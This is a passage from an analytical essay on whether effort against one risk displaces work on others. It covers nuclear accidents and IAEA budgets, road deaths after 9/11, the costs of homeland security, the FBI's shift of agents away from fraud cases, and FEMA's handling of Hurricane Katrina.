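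The accident could plausibly have contributed to the freeze campaign in this way, but the campaign had other powerful causes. Mobilization for Survival began in 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Reagan then took office promising a military build-up. West Germany and the Netherlands had enormous protests against the missiles, though neither had had a comparable reactor accident. Three Mile Island probably helped the freeze campaign a little, but the campaign would probably have grown without it.

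The freeze campaign may have drawn activists away from protests against reactors. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors by then, so activists also had fewer projects to oppose.

### Accidental launches and the size of arsenals

A government could start a nuclear war by mistake. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used this danger to test two theories about whether organisations can run hazardous technology safely. According to the optimistic theory, they can if they train people well, install backups and learn from mistakes. According to the other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accident theory, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose many parts interact in unexpected ways and too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. On this theory, backups can add to the danger because they add more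 parts.

Sagan searched military records and found that American nuclear forces had had many narrow escapes. Their record had seemed to support the optimists, since they had never detonated a weapon by accident or started an unintended war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered pilots to take off. Fighters with nuclear weapons were preparing to leave when an officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop.

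In another case, the danger came from a backup to a warning system. In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. One of its tasks was to watch the early-warning radar there so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could tell whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. If the bomber had hit the radar station and one of its bombs had exploded, the commanders would have lost contact with both and could have concluded that an attack had begun.

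Some supporters of disarmament object to work on preventing such accidents because they fear that people will tolerate large arsenals if they believe the weapons are safe. The same fear of risk compensation made environmentalists avoid the subject of adaptation. Boyer describes reassurance having a similar effect in the late 1960s, when the US government publicised deterrence theory, which holds that neither side will attack if the other can always retaliate. The political scientist Roy Licklider wrote in 1971 that the theory had taken much of the urgency out of disarmament, at least for a while. But deterrence is about deliberate attacks, so this example doesn't show that better locks and alarms have the same effect.

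Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit:

expected accidents per year = number of weapons × yearly chance of an accident per weapon.

If each of 10,000 weapons has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident each year, there would be one accident every ten years on average. Halving the chance would extend that to twenty years, and the government would have to double its arsenal to cancel the gain. The United States added many safety devices after the 1960s, but its stockpile shrank from about 31,000 warheads to fewer than 4,000. The stockpile might have shrunk faster if the weapons had seemed more dangerous. The formula also leaves out the false alarms that worried Sagan, which can involve the whole force at once, and the number of people a deliberate war would kill.

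Safety and arms control have conflicted at least once. When Congress voted in 1992 to end nuclear testing, it first allowed up to 15 more tests, most of them to make weapons safer. President Clinton extended the existing halt and never held those tests. Safety has also been a reason to have fewer weapons ready for use. In 1990 the Pentagon removed one type of missile from bombers on alert because a fire might have set off its explosives and scattered plutonium. Sagan's findings support the same conclusion, since a country that can't make its forces perfectly safe has a reason to keep fewer of them on alert.

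### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama invited the leaders of dozens of countries to the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in April 2010, to discuss how to keep plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials for a nuclear bomb, away from terrorists. Three more summits followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Disarmament campaigners and some non-aligned governments complained that the summits gave priority to a bomb terrorists might build over the thousands governments already had. The summits also dealt mainly with civilian material, although most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military hands.

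There is little evidence that the summits displaced disarmament, though the complaint about priorities is reasonable. Four days before the first summit, Obama and the Russian president signed New START, a treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. In 2013, between the second and third summits, Obama proposed cutting those weapons by up to another third, but Russia did not take up the offer. Russia then annexed Crimea in 2014 and stayed away from the 2016 summit. The quarrel between the two governments held back both disarmament and the summits' work. The leaders could have spent their time together discussing arsenals instead, but the nuclear powers showed no sign of wanting such a meeting.

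### The budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, is the best place to look for displacement between nuclear risks because it pays for work on several of them from one budget. It advises governments on reactor safety and on protecting nuclear material from theft. It also runs safeguards, which are inspections and measurements to check whether countries are secretly using civilian material to make weapons. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, explains that in most years since 1985 governments have let the regular budget rise only with inflation. Under that limit, a programme can grow only if another shrinks, the agency becomes more efficient or someone donates extra money.

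Members of the IAEA were arguing about how to divide its money before Chernobyl. In 1980, according to IAEA minutes, Zaire's delegate objected that safeguards had once again taken the "lion's share". In 1985 the American delegate complained that money for safeguards was falling far behind the growth in nuclear material and facilities. After the explosion in 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Post-Mortem* called for the agency to pay more attention to reactor safety.

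*Managing expectations*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the IAEA considerably expanded its safety programme. But its members soon returned to zero budget growth. *IAEA General Conference deals with nuclear safety, environmental issues* gives the 1990 budget as $162.8 million, with no real increase. The expansion may have taken money from other work, but safeguards at least remained a large programme. A British minister told Parliament that they took 34.38 per cent of the regular budget in 1995 (Hansard, 1995).

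The record is clearer for the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Findlay reports that the agency diverted about 200 staff from normal work and kept its emergency centre open around the clock for 54 days. The response used up all the uncommitted money in the 2012 safety and security budget, and the agency had to make a one-off transfer from other programmes. For 2012 the director general asked members for a budget increase of just over 5 per cent and got 2.1 per cent, about half of which only covered higher prices.

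This displacement was real but mostly temporary. Over the longer period from 2000 to 2015, safety and security took a growing share of the budget, first after the attacks of September 2001 and then after Fukushima. Findlay found that the share for verification, which is mostly safeguards, stayed roughly flat. The share for general management fell, largely because of efficiency savings. The extra share for safety and security therefore seems to have come mainly from general management.

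A flat share can still leave inspectors short of money. Over about 25 years, the number of facilities under safeguards more than tripled and the amount of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium grew sixfold, while the agency kept about 250 inspectors for several years. The agency used cameras and remote monitoring for some of the extra work, but in 2016 it had more than 200 old cameras that it could not afford to replace. Crises over particular countries also drew staff from elsewhere in the agency. Its Iran team could choose the most capable inspectors and analysts, and Findlay expected bottlenecks because the agency is slow to recruit. Donors could cover the extra costs of the Iran work more easily than they could supply experienced inspectors.

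IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) divides the operating budget for 2026 as follows.

| Programme | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
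| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |

Verification gets four times as much money as safety and security combined. Moving half of the safety and security money to verification would raise the verification budget by only an eighth, so competition from accident safety can't explain much of a shortage caused by a threefold increase in facilities. Verification's share is also higher than the 34 per cent that safeguards had in 1995, although the two budgets may divide shared costs differently.

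Both programmes can now do less because of inflation, though their shares of the budget haven't changed. Members agreed to zero nominal growth for 2026, so each programme has the same number of euros as in 2025. The agency had calculated that it needed 3.8 per cent more to keep up with prices, which would have meant €177.9 million for verification and €44.4 million for safety and security. The draft budget for 2027 repeats the freeze, which G-77 (2026), the group of developing countries, describes as another 3.8 per cent reduction.

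Voluntary payments reduce the competition for the regular budget. Nuclear security, the work against theft and terrorism, gets only €7.3 million from that budget in 2026 and needs another €43 million from elsewhere. A government worried about terrorists can pay for this work without taking money from inspections. However, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) warns that donors may gain too much influence over what the agency does.

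The agency's most urgent problem in 2026 has been late payment by its members. The United States and China owe 45 per cent of the annual budget between them, and Carlson and Tilemann say both have increasingly failed to pay on time. Unpaid contributions reached €124.2 million, more than a quarter of what members owed for 2025. According to EU (2026), the director general warned in June that the agency could keep operating only until mid-August. The shortage threatens both reactor safety and weapons inspections.

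## Terrorism after 2001: fear, road deaths and the cost of security

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Many Americans then avoided flying, and governments and companies began spending tens of billions of dollars a year more on security. Both reactions may have led to deaths, the first because people drove instead, which is more dangerous than flying, and the second because the money could have saved more people from other dangers.

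### How people judge hazards

Psychologists were already puzzled that people feared nuclear power far more than its death toll seemed to justify. From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate how risky dozens of hazards were, from reactors to bicycles. People also rated whether victims had any control over each hazard, whether it was new and whether it could kill many people at once.

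Many of these qualities tended to go together. Slovic called one cluster "dread", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed yearly deaths much more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts put it 20th and motor vehicles first. Slovic didn't conclude that the public was simply wrong, because people may also care about fairness, or about what one accident reveals about the chance of a worse one, and a count of deaths leaves both out.

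In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the German psychologist Gigerenzer uses "dread risk" more narrowly, for rare events that kill many people at once. Preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals, but the patients died one by one, and few people avoid hospitals because of these errors. Gigerenzer considers several explanations for the fear of dread risks: our ancestors lived in small bands that might not have survived losing many members at once, most people don't know how the risks compare, and drivers feel in control. He finds none of these sufficient alone. A car passenger, for example, has little control but usually feels little fear.

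### Did fear of flying kill people on the roads?

Gigerenzer reasoned that if some Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks, some of them would have died as a result, because driving is more dangerous. Driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

He first tested this in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), using data for the last three months of 2001. He estimated 353 extra road deaths, more than the 256 passengers he counted as dying on the hijacked planes. His 2006 paper extended the period to September 2002. The number of fatal crashes in a given month had hardly changed from year to year between 1996 and 2000, so he took each month's five-year average as its baseline. He then added nine, because the first eight months of 2001 had been slightly worse than average. The calculation was

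extra deaths = (actual fatal crashes − expected fatal crashes) × deaths per fatal crash.

In the 12 months after the September 11 attacks, the United States had 1,505 more fatal road crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 additional deaths. Fatal crashes exceeded the baseline in every one of those months, and the excess then disappeared.

Nobody recorded who drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked at total mileage. In the first eight months of 2001, Americans drove 0.9 per cent more than a year earlier. From October 2001 to September 2002, they drove about 3 per cent more. Growth then fell to 0.5 per cent. On rural interstates, the motorways people use for long trips, growth reached 5.2 per cent in late 2001.

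The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon did more to rule out other causes. They used records of road deaths from 1994 to 2003 and allowed for trends, weather and road conditions. They also compared deaths involving private vehicles with deaths involving commercial ones and found that only the private deaths rose, according to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005). Bad weather endangers both groups, but lorry drivers don't choose between driving and flying. In the version of the study published in 2009, they estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total by the end of 2003.

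Their estimate includes the effects of both fear and longer airport queues. Simon told the newspaper that they could not distinguish between the two.

### How much more did Americans drive?

Most of these researchers agree that road deaths rose, but some doubt that avoiding planes was the main reason. According to *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019), the psychologist Jenny Su and colleagues objected in 2009 that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91 per cent a year since 1970. Growth of about 3 per cent was therefore normal, and the slow growth before the attacks, during a recession, was the exception.

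The comparison year also matters. Americans drove 5.5 per cent less in December 2000 than in December 1999, according to preliminary figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2000). That drop alone would reduce driving for the whole quarter by nearly 2 per cent. This low base could explain most of the apparent acceleration in driving in late 2001, but not the growth of around 3 per cent that continued into September 2002.

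The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Estimated Impacts of September 11th on US Travel* (2006) used data from 1990 to August 2001 to forecast how much Americans would have travelled without the attacks. From 12 September 2001 to May 2002, they drove an average of 225.1 billion miles a month, almost exactly the forecast of 225.0 billion. They flew 46.4 billion passenger miles a month, 20 per cent below the forecast of 58.1 billion.

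The analysts did find some switching from flying to driving when they also allowed for economic conditions. A 10 per cent fall in flying went with a rise of about 0.41 per cent in driving, so a 20 per cent fall would mean about 0.8 per cent more driving. Roughly 3,500 people a month were dying on American roads, so if the extra miles were as dangerous as average ones, they would have caused nearly 30 deaths a month. Blalock and colleagues estimated that driving had risen by 4.8 per cent, and attributed to this about 185 of the 327 additional monthly deaths they calculated. The two estimates of extra driving differ about sixfold, and the estimates of deaths from it differ at least as much.

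### Where the extra deaths happened

The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan's finding that local roads accounted for 45 per cent of the increase in deaths. Driving on rural interstates was 4 per cent above expectations, but deaths there were only 1 per cent above. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered a disproportionate share of the rise. If people had simply driven to the places they would have flown to, most of the extra deaths should have been on long-distance roads.

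Sivak and Flannagan estimated 1,018 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, almost three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same months. They projected deaths from the trend between 2000 and 2001, whereas he used a five-year average. People drove unusually little in December 2000, which may have made their baseline too low and their estimate too high.

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a comment on Gigerenzer's work, Oliver Kuss and others objected that national totals can't show why any particular person was on the road. Flying can fall and road deaths can rise even if the people who stopped flying weren't in the fatal crashes. Ayton and colleagues mention that fatal crashes involving out-of-state drivers rose more than those involving local drivers, which partly answers the objection.

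Su and colleagues thought stress had caused the extra road deaths. They found an increase in deaths only in the Northeast, close to the attacks, where the police also recorded more offences involving drink or drugs. They found no significant national increase in driving, but their test used only nine monthly totals and could easily have missed an increase. In 2012 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared the states in more detail. In the last three months of 2001, driving rose by a monthly average of 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 in the same months of earlier years. It rose most in states with many highways and cars, and road deaths rose where driving rose rather than near New York.

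Stress or distraction can make driving more dangerous. Brace's *Traffic Accidents Increase the Day After a Mass Shooting* reports a study of ten American shootings between 2008 and 2023, which found that road deaths were 14.3 per cent higher the next day. Those shootings gave people little reason to drive instead of fly. But a one-day effect can't explain a year of extra deaths after the September 11 attacks. Deonandan and Backwell's *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11* (2011) found no appreciable change in the road death rate in the 20 days after the attacks, when stress was presumably at its worst, although minor injuries increased.

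At least several hundred more people than expected probably died on American roads in the year after the attacks, and some of them would have lived if they had flown. Gigerenzer's estimate of 1,595 deaths from avoiding planes is probably too high, because he attributed every excess road death to that cause.

### Madrid and London

Bombers killed about 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004. López-Rousseau found in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005) that Spaniards avoided trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal road accidents also fell. Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States and better public transport, and decades of bombings may have made people less easily frightened.

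In July 2005 bombers killed 52 people on London's Underground and a bus. Ayton and colleagues compared travel afterwards with forecasts based on earlier years. Londoners made 7.1 per cent fewer Underground journeys and 10.6 per cent more bicycle journeys. In the second half of the year 1,604 cyclists were injured or killed, 214 more than predicted, while car casualties did not rise. Cyclist casualties had been about 3 per cent above the forecast before the attacks, and allowing for that would reduce the excess to about 175.

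Airport-style security can't explain the change in London, because passengers did not face it on the Underground. Driving into the centre was expensive, so frightened passengers were more likely to cycle. The same kind of fear can lead to more deaths, more injuries or neither, depending on what other ways people have to travel.

Travellers exchanged one danger for another, which can happen even if governments give each danger the attention it deserves. None of this shows that road safety lost money or staff to counter-terrorism.

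### What the added security cost

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), political scientist John Mueller and civil engineer Mark Stewart estimated that American governments and companies had spent an extra $690 billion, in 2010 dollars, on domestic security in the decade after the 2001 attacks. They estimated that side effects such as airport delays, insurance premiums and the economic drag of higher taxes cost another $417 billion. Neither figure includes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

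The side effects of airport screening include road deaths. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes Mueller and Stewart's figure of 500 deaths a year among people who drove short distances to avoid it. Mueller and Stewart valued each life at $6.5 million, the government's figure, which gives about $3.2 billion a year. They applied that rate to the whole decade, although fewer people may have chosen to drive as they got used to the queues.

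To judge a security measure, Mueller and Stewart calculated

benefit = yearly chance of an attack × losses from the attack × share of the risk the measure removes.

If more than one attack a year is likely, the first term becomes the expected number of attacks. A measure is worthwhile if its benefit at least equals its cost.

In 2009 the added spending by federal, state and local government was $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the security in place before 2001 had already removed half the risk and that the added spending removed another 45 per cent of the original risk. Only 5 per cent would then remain, a generous assumption. For attacks that each cause $100 million of damage, about what the failed car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010 might have done, the number needed to break even is

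$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 a year.

This is the number of attacks that would succeed each year if there were no security. Mueller and Stewart describe it as the number the added measures must stop or protect against, but on their own assumptions those measures would prevent only 45 per cent, or 750 a year, which is still about two a day. The table repeats the calculation for larger attacks.

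| Loss per attack | Attacks a year without any security | Attacks a year the added spending must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 | 750 |
| $1 billion | 167 | 75 |
| $10 billion | 17 | 7.5 |
| $200 billion, roughly the cost of 11 September | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear explosion in a large city | 0.033 | 0.015 |

Mueller and Stewart blamed the overspending partly on probability neglect, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for focusing on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is. The Department of Homeland Security often scored a possible target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the scores. A target with 75 points for vulnerability and consequences but none for likelihood would rank above one with 40 and 20. Multiplying the scores would have given the first target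 zero. The department also began installing body scanners, at $1.2 billion a year, apparently without the cost-benefit study that government auditors had called important.

### Replies to the calculation

Defenders of the spending can argue that there were few attacks because it worked. Plots abandoned because of tighter security leave no record, so a low death toll doesn't prove the money was wasted. The deadliest terrorist attack in the United States between 2002 and 2025, at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, killed 49 people, and an attacker in New Orleans killed 14 on New Year's Day 2025. There might have been many more such attacks without the added security.

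The break-even calculation already allows for successful prevention, though, because it estimates how many attacks there would have to be without it. Hundreds a year is hard to believe. The United States had far fewer before 2001, when it spent much less, and shopping centres and commuter trains remained easy targets afterwards. The early spending is easier to defend than the spending in 2011, when officials had ten more years of evidence. Soon after the 2001 attacks, intelligence agencies thought there might be 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the country, and a man tried to blow up another airliner 14 weeks after the attacks.

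A stronger reply is that future attacks could be much worse than past ones. Mueller (2004), in *A False Sense of Insecurity?*, called extreme events "aberrations, rather than harbingers" and noted that no terrorist attack apart from 11 September had killed more than 329 people. That is no longer true, since attackers led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. But Hamas governed a neighbouring territory and had thousands of fighters, which no group planning attacks inside the United States has had.

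The last row of the table shows how much the size of the loss matters. If terrorists would otherwise destroy a city with a nuclear bomb once every 30 years, the added spending would pay for itself by removing 45 per cent of that risk. But Mueller and Stewart note that most of the money was spent on protecting against much smaller attacks, such as amateur bombings. Searching shoes at an airport does little to stop a nuclear bomb. The nuclear case is therefore a better argument for guarding plutonium and enriched uranium than for the security budget as a whole.

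Individual security measures can pass a cost-benefit test even when total security spending fails it. In an earlier study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller found that stronger cockpit doors were a cheap way to save lives and that armed air marshals were not.

Fear makes people miserable, damages airlines and may put travellers on the roads, so a government could reasonably pay to reduce it even if the danger is small. Mueller and Stewart answered that people may be irrational with their own money but officials shouldn't be "irrational with other people's money". This dismisses fear too quickly, since the distress is real even when the danger is exaggerated. A better objection is that the benefit would have to be large to justify the spending. If reassurance prevented 1,595 road deaths every year, at $6.5 million each, it would be worth about $10 billion, less than a seventh of the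 $75 billion annual cost. The remaining cost would be more than $200 a year for every American.

The security measures would also have to reassure travellers. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun that visible security reduces demand for air travel, so some of the measures may have led more people to drive. Telling travellers how safe flying is, as Kadiyali and Gigerenzer both proposed, would cost much less, though there is little evidence that statistics calm frightened people.

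### Would the money have saved lives elsewhere?

Ayton and colleagues cite Stewart and Mueller's estimate that the increase in homeland security spending cost $64 million to $600 million per life saved. American regulators usually consider $1 million to $10 million reasonable. At $10 million per life, $75 billion a year could save 7,500 people annually if the government could find enough suitable projects. Road safety would be an obvious candidate, since about 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024.

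This is strong evidence of a high opportunity cost, but it doesn't show displacement. Mueller and Stewart don't show that the $75 billion had been budgeted for road safety before it went to homeland security. They report that by 2008 homeland security spending had overtaken spending on all crime by $15 billion, but that happened because the homeland security budget grew very fast, not because crime spending was cut to pay for it.

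Mueller and Stewart list possible displacement that they left out of their total. Criminals may have benefited while the police and the FBI concentrated on terrorism, and a Department of Homeland Security less focused on terrorism might have limited the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Later cuts to health care and education may also have helped to pay for security and the wars. Mueller and Stewart don't quantify any of these effects, but records of reassigned FBI agents, emergency grants and biodefence budgets allow a closer check on some transfers.

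The federal government had a surplus in 2001 and a deficit from 2002, so it probably borrowed much of the money for added security rather than taking it from other programs. Without the attacks, Congress would probably have borrowed less or cut taxes further rather than spend another $75 billion a year on making roads safer.

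## The FBI and FEMA after terrorism became the first priority

Congress could borrow to fund counter-terrorism after 2001, but experienced investigators could not be obtained that way, so the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) took many of its extra counter-terrorism agents from work on drugs, robbery and fraud. Auditors could later count these agents because the FBI records how its agents spend their time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters, is a less clear case of counter-terrorism crowding out other work. It became part of a department built to fight terrorism, and two and a half years later it responded badly to Hurricane Katrina.

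### How many agents the FBI moved

In May 2002, FBI director Robert Mueller issued a list of ten priorities. Preventing terrorist attacks came first and stopping foreign spies second. Public corruption was fourth, major white-collar crime seventh and significant violent crime eighth. He also transferred more than 500 agents from criminal work to terrorism.

Field offices went well beyond this plan. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004) compared the agents assigned to each kind of work with those who did it. In the year to September 2003, the FBI assigned 2,811 field agents to terrorism and related intelligence work but used 3,656. Nearly all the additional agents came from other duties.

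The gap between formal and actual cuts had widened by the time the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005). Between 2000 and 2004, the FBI formally cut 1,143 positions from traditional crime, but the number of agents actually working on it fell by 2,190, or a third. FBI officials said this happened because headquarters had told field offices to address every terrorism matter. One office that had at least nine drug squads before the September 11 attacks had three by April 2005.

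| | Agents, 2000 | Agents, 2004 | Change | Cases opened, 2000 | Cases opened, 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crime | 1,641 | 1,335 | −19% | 17,402 | 10,463 | −40% |
| Violent crime | 1,257 | 890 | −29% | 32,535 | 17,299 | −47% |
| Drug trafficking, gangs and major theft | 1,233 | 676 | −45% | 6,473 | 3,025 | −53% |
| Transnational crime | 728 | 472 | −35% | 1,206 | 660 | −45% |
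| Corruption in government | 744 | 547 | −26% | 2,491 | 1,438 | −42% |
| Civil rights | 162 | 122 | −25% | 2,675 | 1,566 | −41% |
| All traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |

The agent total also includes a drug task force that the table doesn't list separately.

The number of cases fell more steeply than the number of agents in every row, partly because the FBI gave up small cases first. It cut the number of agents working on bank frauds under $100,000 from 111 to 20, but put more agents on corporate fraud after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It also stopped pursuing many violent fugitives. It opened 11,617 fewer of those cases in 2003 than in 2000, a drop equal to about 40 per cent of the total fall in criminal cases by 2004. A fugitive case can take much less work than a fraud investigation, so the fall in agents shows better than the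 fall in cases how much work the FBI stopped doing.

### Who took over the work

Fewer FBI cases need not mean less law enforcement if other agencies take on the cases the FBI drops. The Inspector General surveyed 3,514 state and local agencies, and 1,265 replied. On white-collar crime, 61 per cent said the FBI's shift in priorities had not affected their investigations, 11 per cent said it had helped and 9 per cent said it had harmed them. For drugs, organised crime and violent crime, only 5 or 6 per cent reported harm.

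These answers may understate the effect, because a small police department that had never investigated bank fraud would notice no difference when the FBI stopped doing so. In interviews, local officials described heavier caseloads and said they lacked the staff, expertise and legal authority for complicated financial cases. The interviews weren't representative, because the Inspector General had chosen some of the departments for having reported an effect, good or bad. But prosecutors' records supported the complaint about fraud, showing that other agencies had generally not made up for the FBI's withdrawal from bank fraud cases.

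Other agencies offset more of the FBI's decline in drug cases. The FBI sent federal prosecutors 1,593 fewer drug matters in 2004 than in 2000, while the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the federal firearms agency together sent 558 more, replacing about a third of the loss. The FBI had supplied only a sixth of all federal drug matters to begin with, so the total from all agencies fell by 10 per cent, partly because immigration and customs investigators also sent fewer.

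The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was more cautious than the FBI's critics. Its *FBI Transformation* (2004) called the data inconclusive on how the shift had affected enforcement against traditional crime. The FBI had moved staff, but it was harder to show that more criminals had gone free as a result. Violent crime in the United States was lower in 2004 than in 2000, and local police handle most of it.

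### Did financial fraud increase before 2008?

Lasting harm is most likely in fraud, because local police could do the least about it. Chris Swecker, then head of the FBI's criminal division, warned a House subcommittee in October 2004 that mortgage fraud could damage the economy, according to the Justice Department's account to the commission investigating the financial crisis (2010). The FBI repeatedly asked for more agents for work other than terrorism. The Bush administration refused every year and approved no new agents for financial crime, according to a *New York Times* investigation carried by Business Standard in 2008.

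According to the newspaper's figures, relayed by China Daily (2008), the FBI had lost more than 600 agents who investigated white-collar crime, over a third of the 2001 number. Fraud prosecutions involving financial institutions fell by nearly half between 2000 and 2007. In the 2007 fiscal year, the FBI had 120 agents investigating mortgage fraud nationwide.

When the FBI finally expanded that work, it again took agents from other investigations. *FBI to expand its probe of mortgages* (Chandler, 2008) reported that in June 2008 the bureau ordered more than two dozen field offices to stop some financial-crime investigations and concentrate on mortgages. The following year, Robert Mueller told senators that the bureau had shifted resources from other criminal programmes to deal with the financial crisis (JURIST, *FBI director says financial fraud cases are limiting ability*, 2009).

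All this shows that enforcement fell, but fraud might have risen during a housing boom even with a full team of investigators. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement*, looked for a comparison within the United States. After the attacks, some FBI offices moved more of their effort to counter-terrorism than others, and Nguyen used differences in local Muslim populations to help explain which ones. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

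effect = change where the shift was large − change where the shift was small.

Suppose fraud referrals to prosecutors fall from 100 to 60 in offices that moved many agents, and from 100 to 85 in offices that moved few. The estimated effect of moving many agents rather than few is −40 − (−15) = −25 referrals. The other 15 of the 40 lost referrals could have come from something that affected the whole country, such as a change in the law.

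Nguyen found that white-collar referrals fell more in offices that made larger shifts. Wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions also rose more in the areas those offices covered. This is the best evidence that moving agents increased crime as well as reducing the number of cases. It holds only if fraud would have followed similar trends in areas with larger and smaller shifts without the attacks. It might not have, because large cities, which have many Muslim residents, may also have had more of the financial business in which fraud was growing.

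Eric Holder, then attorney general, said the transfers may have made risky banking practices harder to pursue, according to Claims Journal's *Commission Presses U.S. AG Holder on FBI's Mortgage Fraud Focus* (2010). Critics sometimes go further and blame the transfers for the financial crisis itself. Extra agents would also have needed leads, and a retired FBI official quoted by the blog Crooks and Liars (2009) complained that banking regulators had never sent the bureau the tips it needed. Prosecutors must also prove that an executive knew about a fraud, which is difficult if the executive took care not to find out.

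Counter-terrorism had left the FBI short of fraud investigators, but its managers also didn't treat mortgage fraud as urgent after the crisis, when they had money for it. *Watchdog Calls Out DOJ For Mortgage Fraud Response* (Breslow, 2014) described how Congress gave the FBI $196 million to investigate mortgage fraud between 2009 and 2011, yet the FBI ranked it as its lowest criminal threat. Much of the reckless lending was also legal. More prosecutions might have deterred dishonest brokers and saved some families from ruin, but they would probably not have prevented the crash.

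### FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 by combining 22 agencies. FEMA joined it in March 2003. FEMA's director had reported to the president but now reported to a secretary whose first concern was terrorism. The department also gave other offices much of FEMA's responsibility for helping states prepare for disasters. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA from 2003, warned his superiors that year that losing this responsibility would damage the agency's relations with the states.

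Most of the new preparedness money went through an office that the Justice Department had set up in 1998 to help local emergency services prepare for terrorism. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) reports that the office's grants to states and some cities grew from about $91 million in 2001 to about $2.7 billion in 2003. Another GAO report from that year, with the same main title, puts the department's awards to state and local governments at $11.3 billion over four years. The department directed most of its grants for emergency services towards preparing for terrorism.

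Nearly all of this was new money, so a high terrorism share doesn't show that preparation for storms shrank. Some of the money also helped with other disasters. GAO found that almost all the capabilities the department wanted local services to have, apart from those for preventing attacks, were useful in any kind of emergency. A radio bought for a chemical attack, for example, also works in a flood. Even if only a tenth of the 2003 grants had been useful against natural disasters, that would have been $270 million, three times the whole programme in 2001. The grants had a high opportunity cost for places with hurricanes and little risk of terrorism, but they are weak evidence that spending on terrorism displaced preparation for natural disasters.

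FEMA's loss of staff and authority is better evidence. The agency had hundreds of unfilled posts by the time of Hurricane Katrina, and it had less to offer state officials once other offices controlled grants and planning.

### What the Katrina inquiries concluded

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, flooded about four-fifths of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. Thousands waited for days at the city's Superdome and convention centre without enough food, water or medical care.

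"A Failure of Initiative", a House committee report published in February 2006, blamed every level of government. The city's mayor ordered a mandatory evacuation less than a day before the storm arrived, the federal government carried out parts of its national response plan late or not at all, and FEMA had too few trained and experienced people.

The Senate's homeland security committee came closer to the displacement argument that May in "Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared". It concluded that FEMA's relations with state and local officials, once a strength, had weakened, partly because some grant programmes had moved elsewhere in the department. But it also found that FEMA had never been able to handle a catastrophe on this scale, even as an independent agency, and that Brown lacked the leadership skills for the job. The committee wanted to replace FEMA with a stronger agency inside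 the same department, so it evidently didn't think that being in the department was the main problem.

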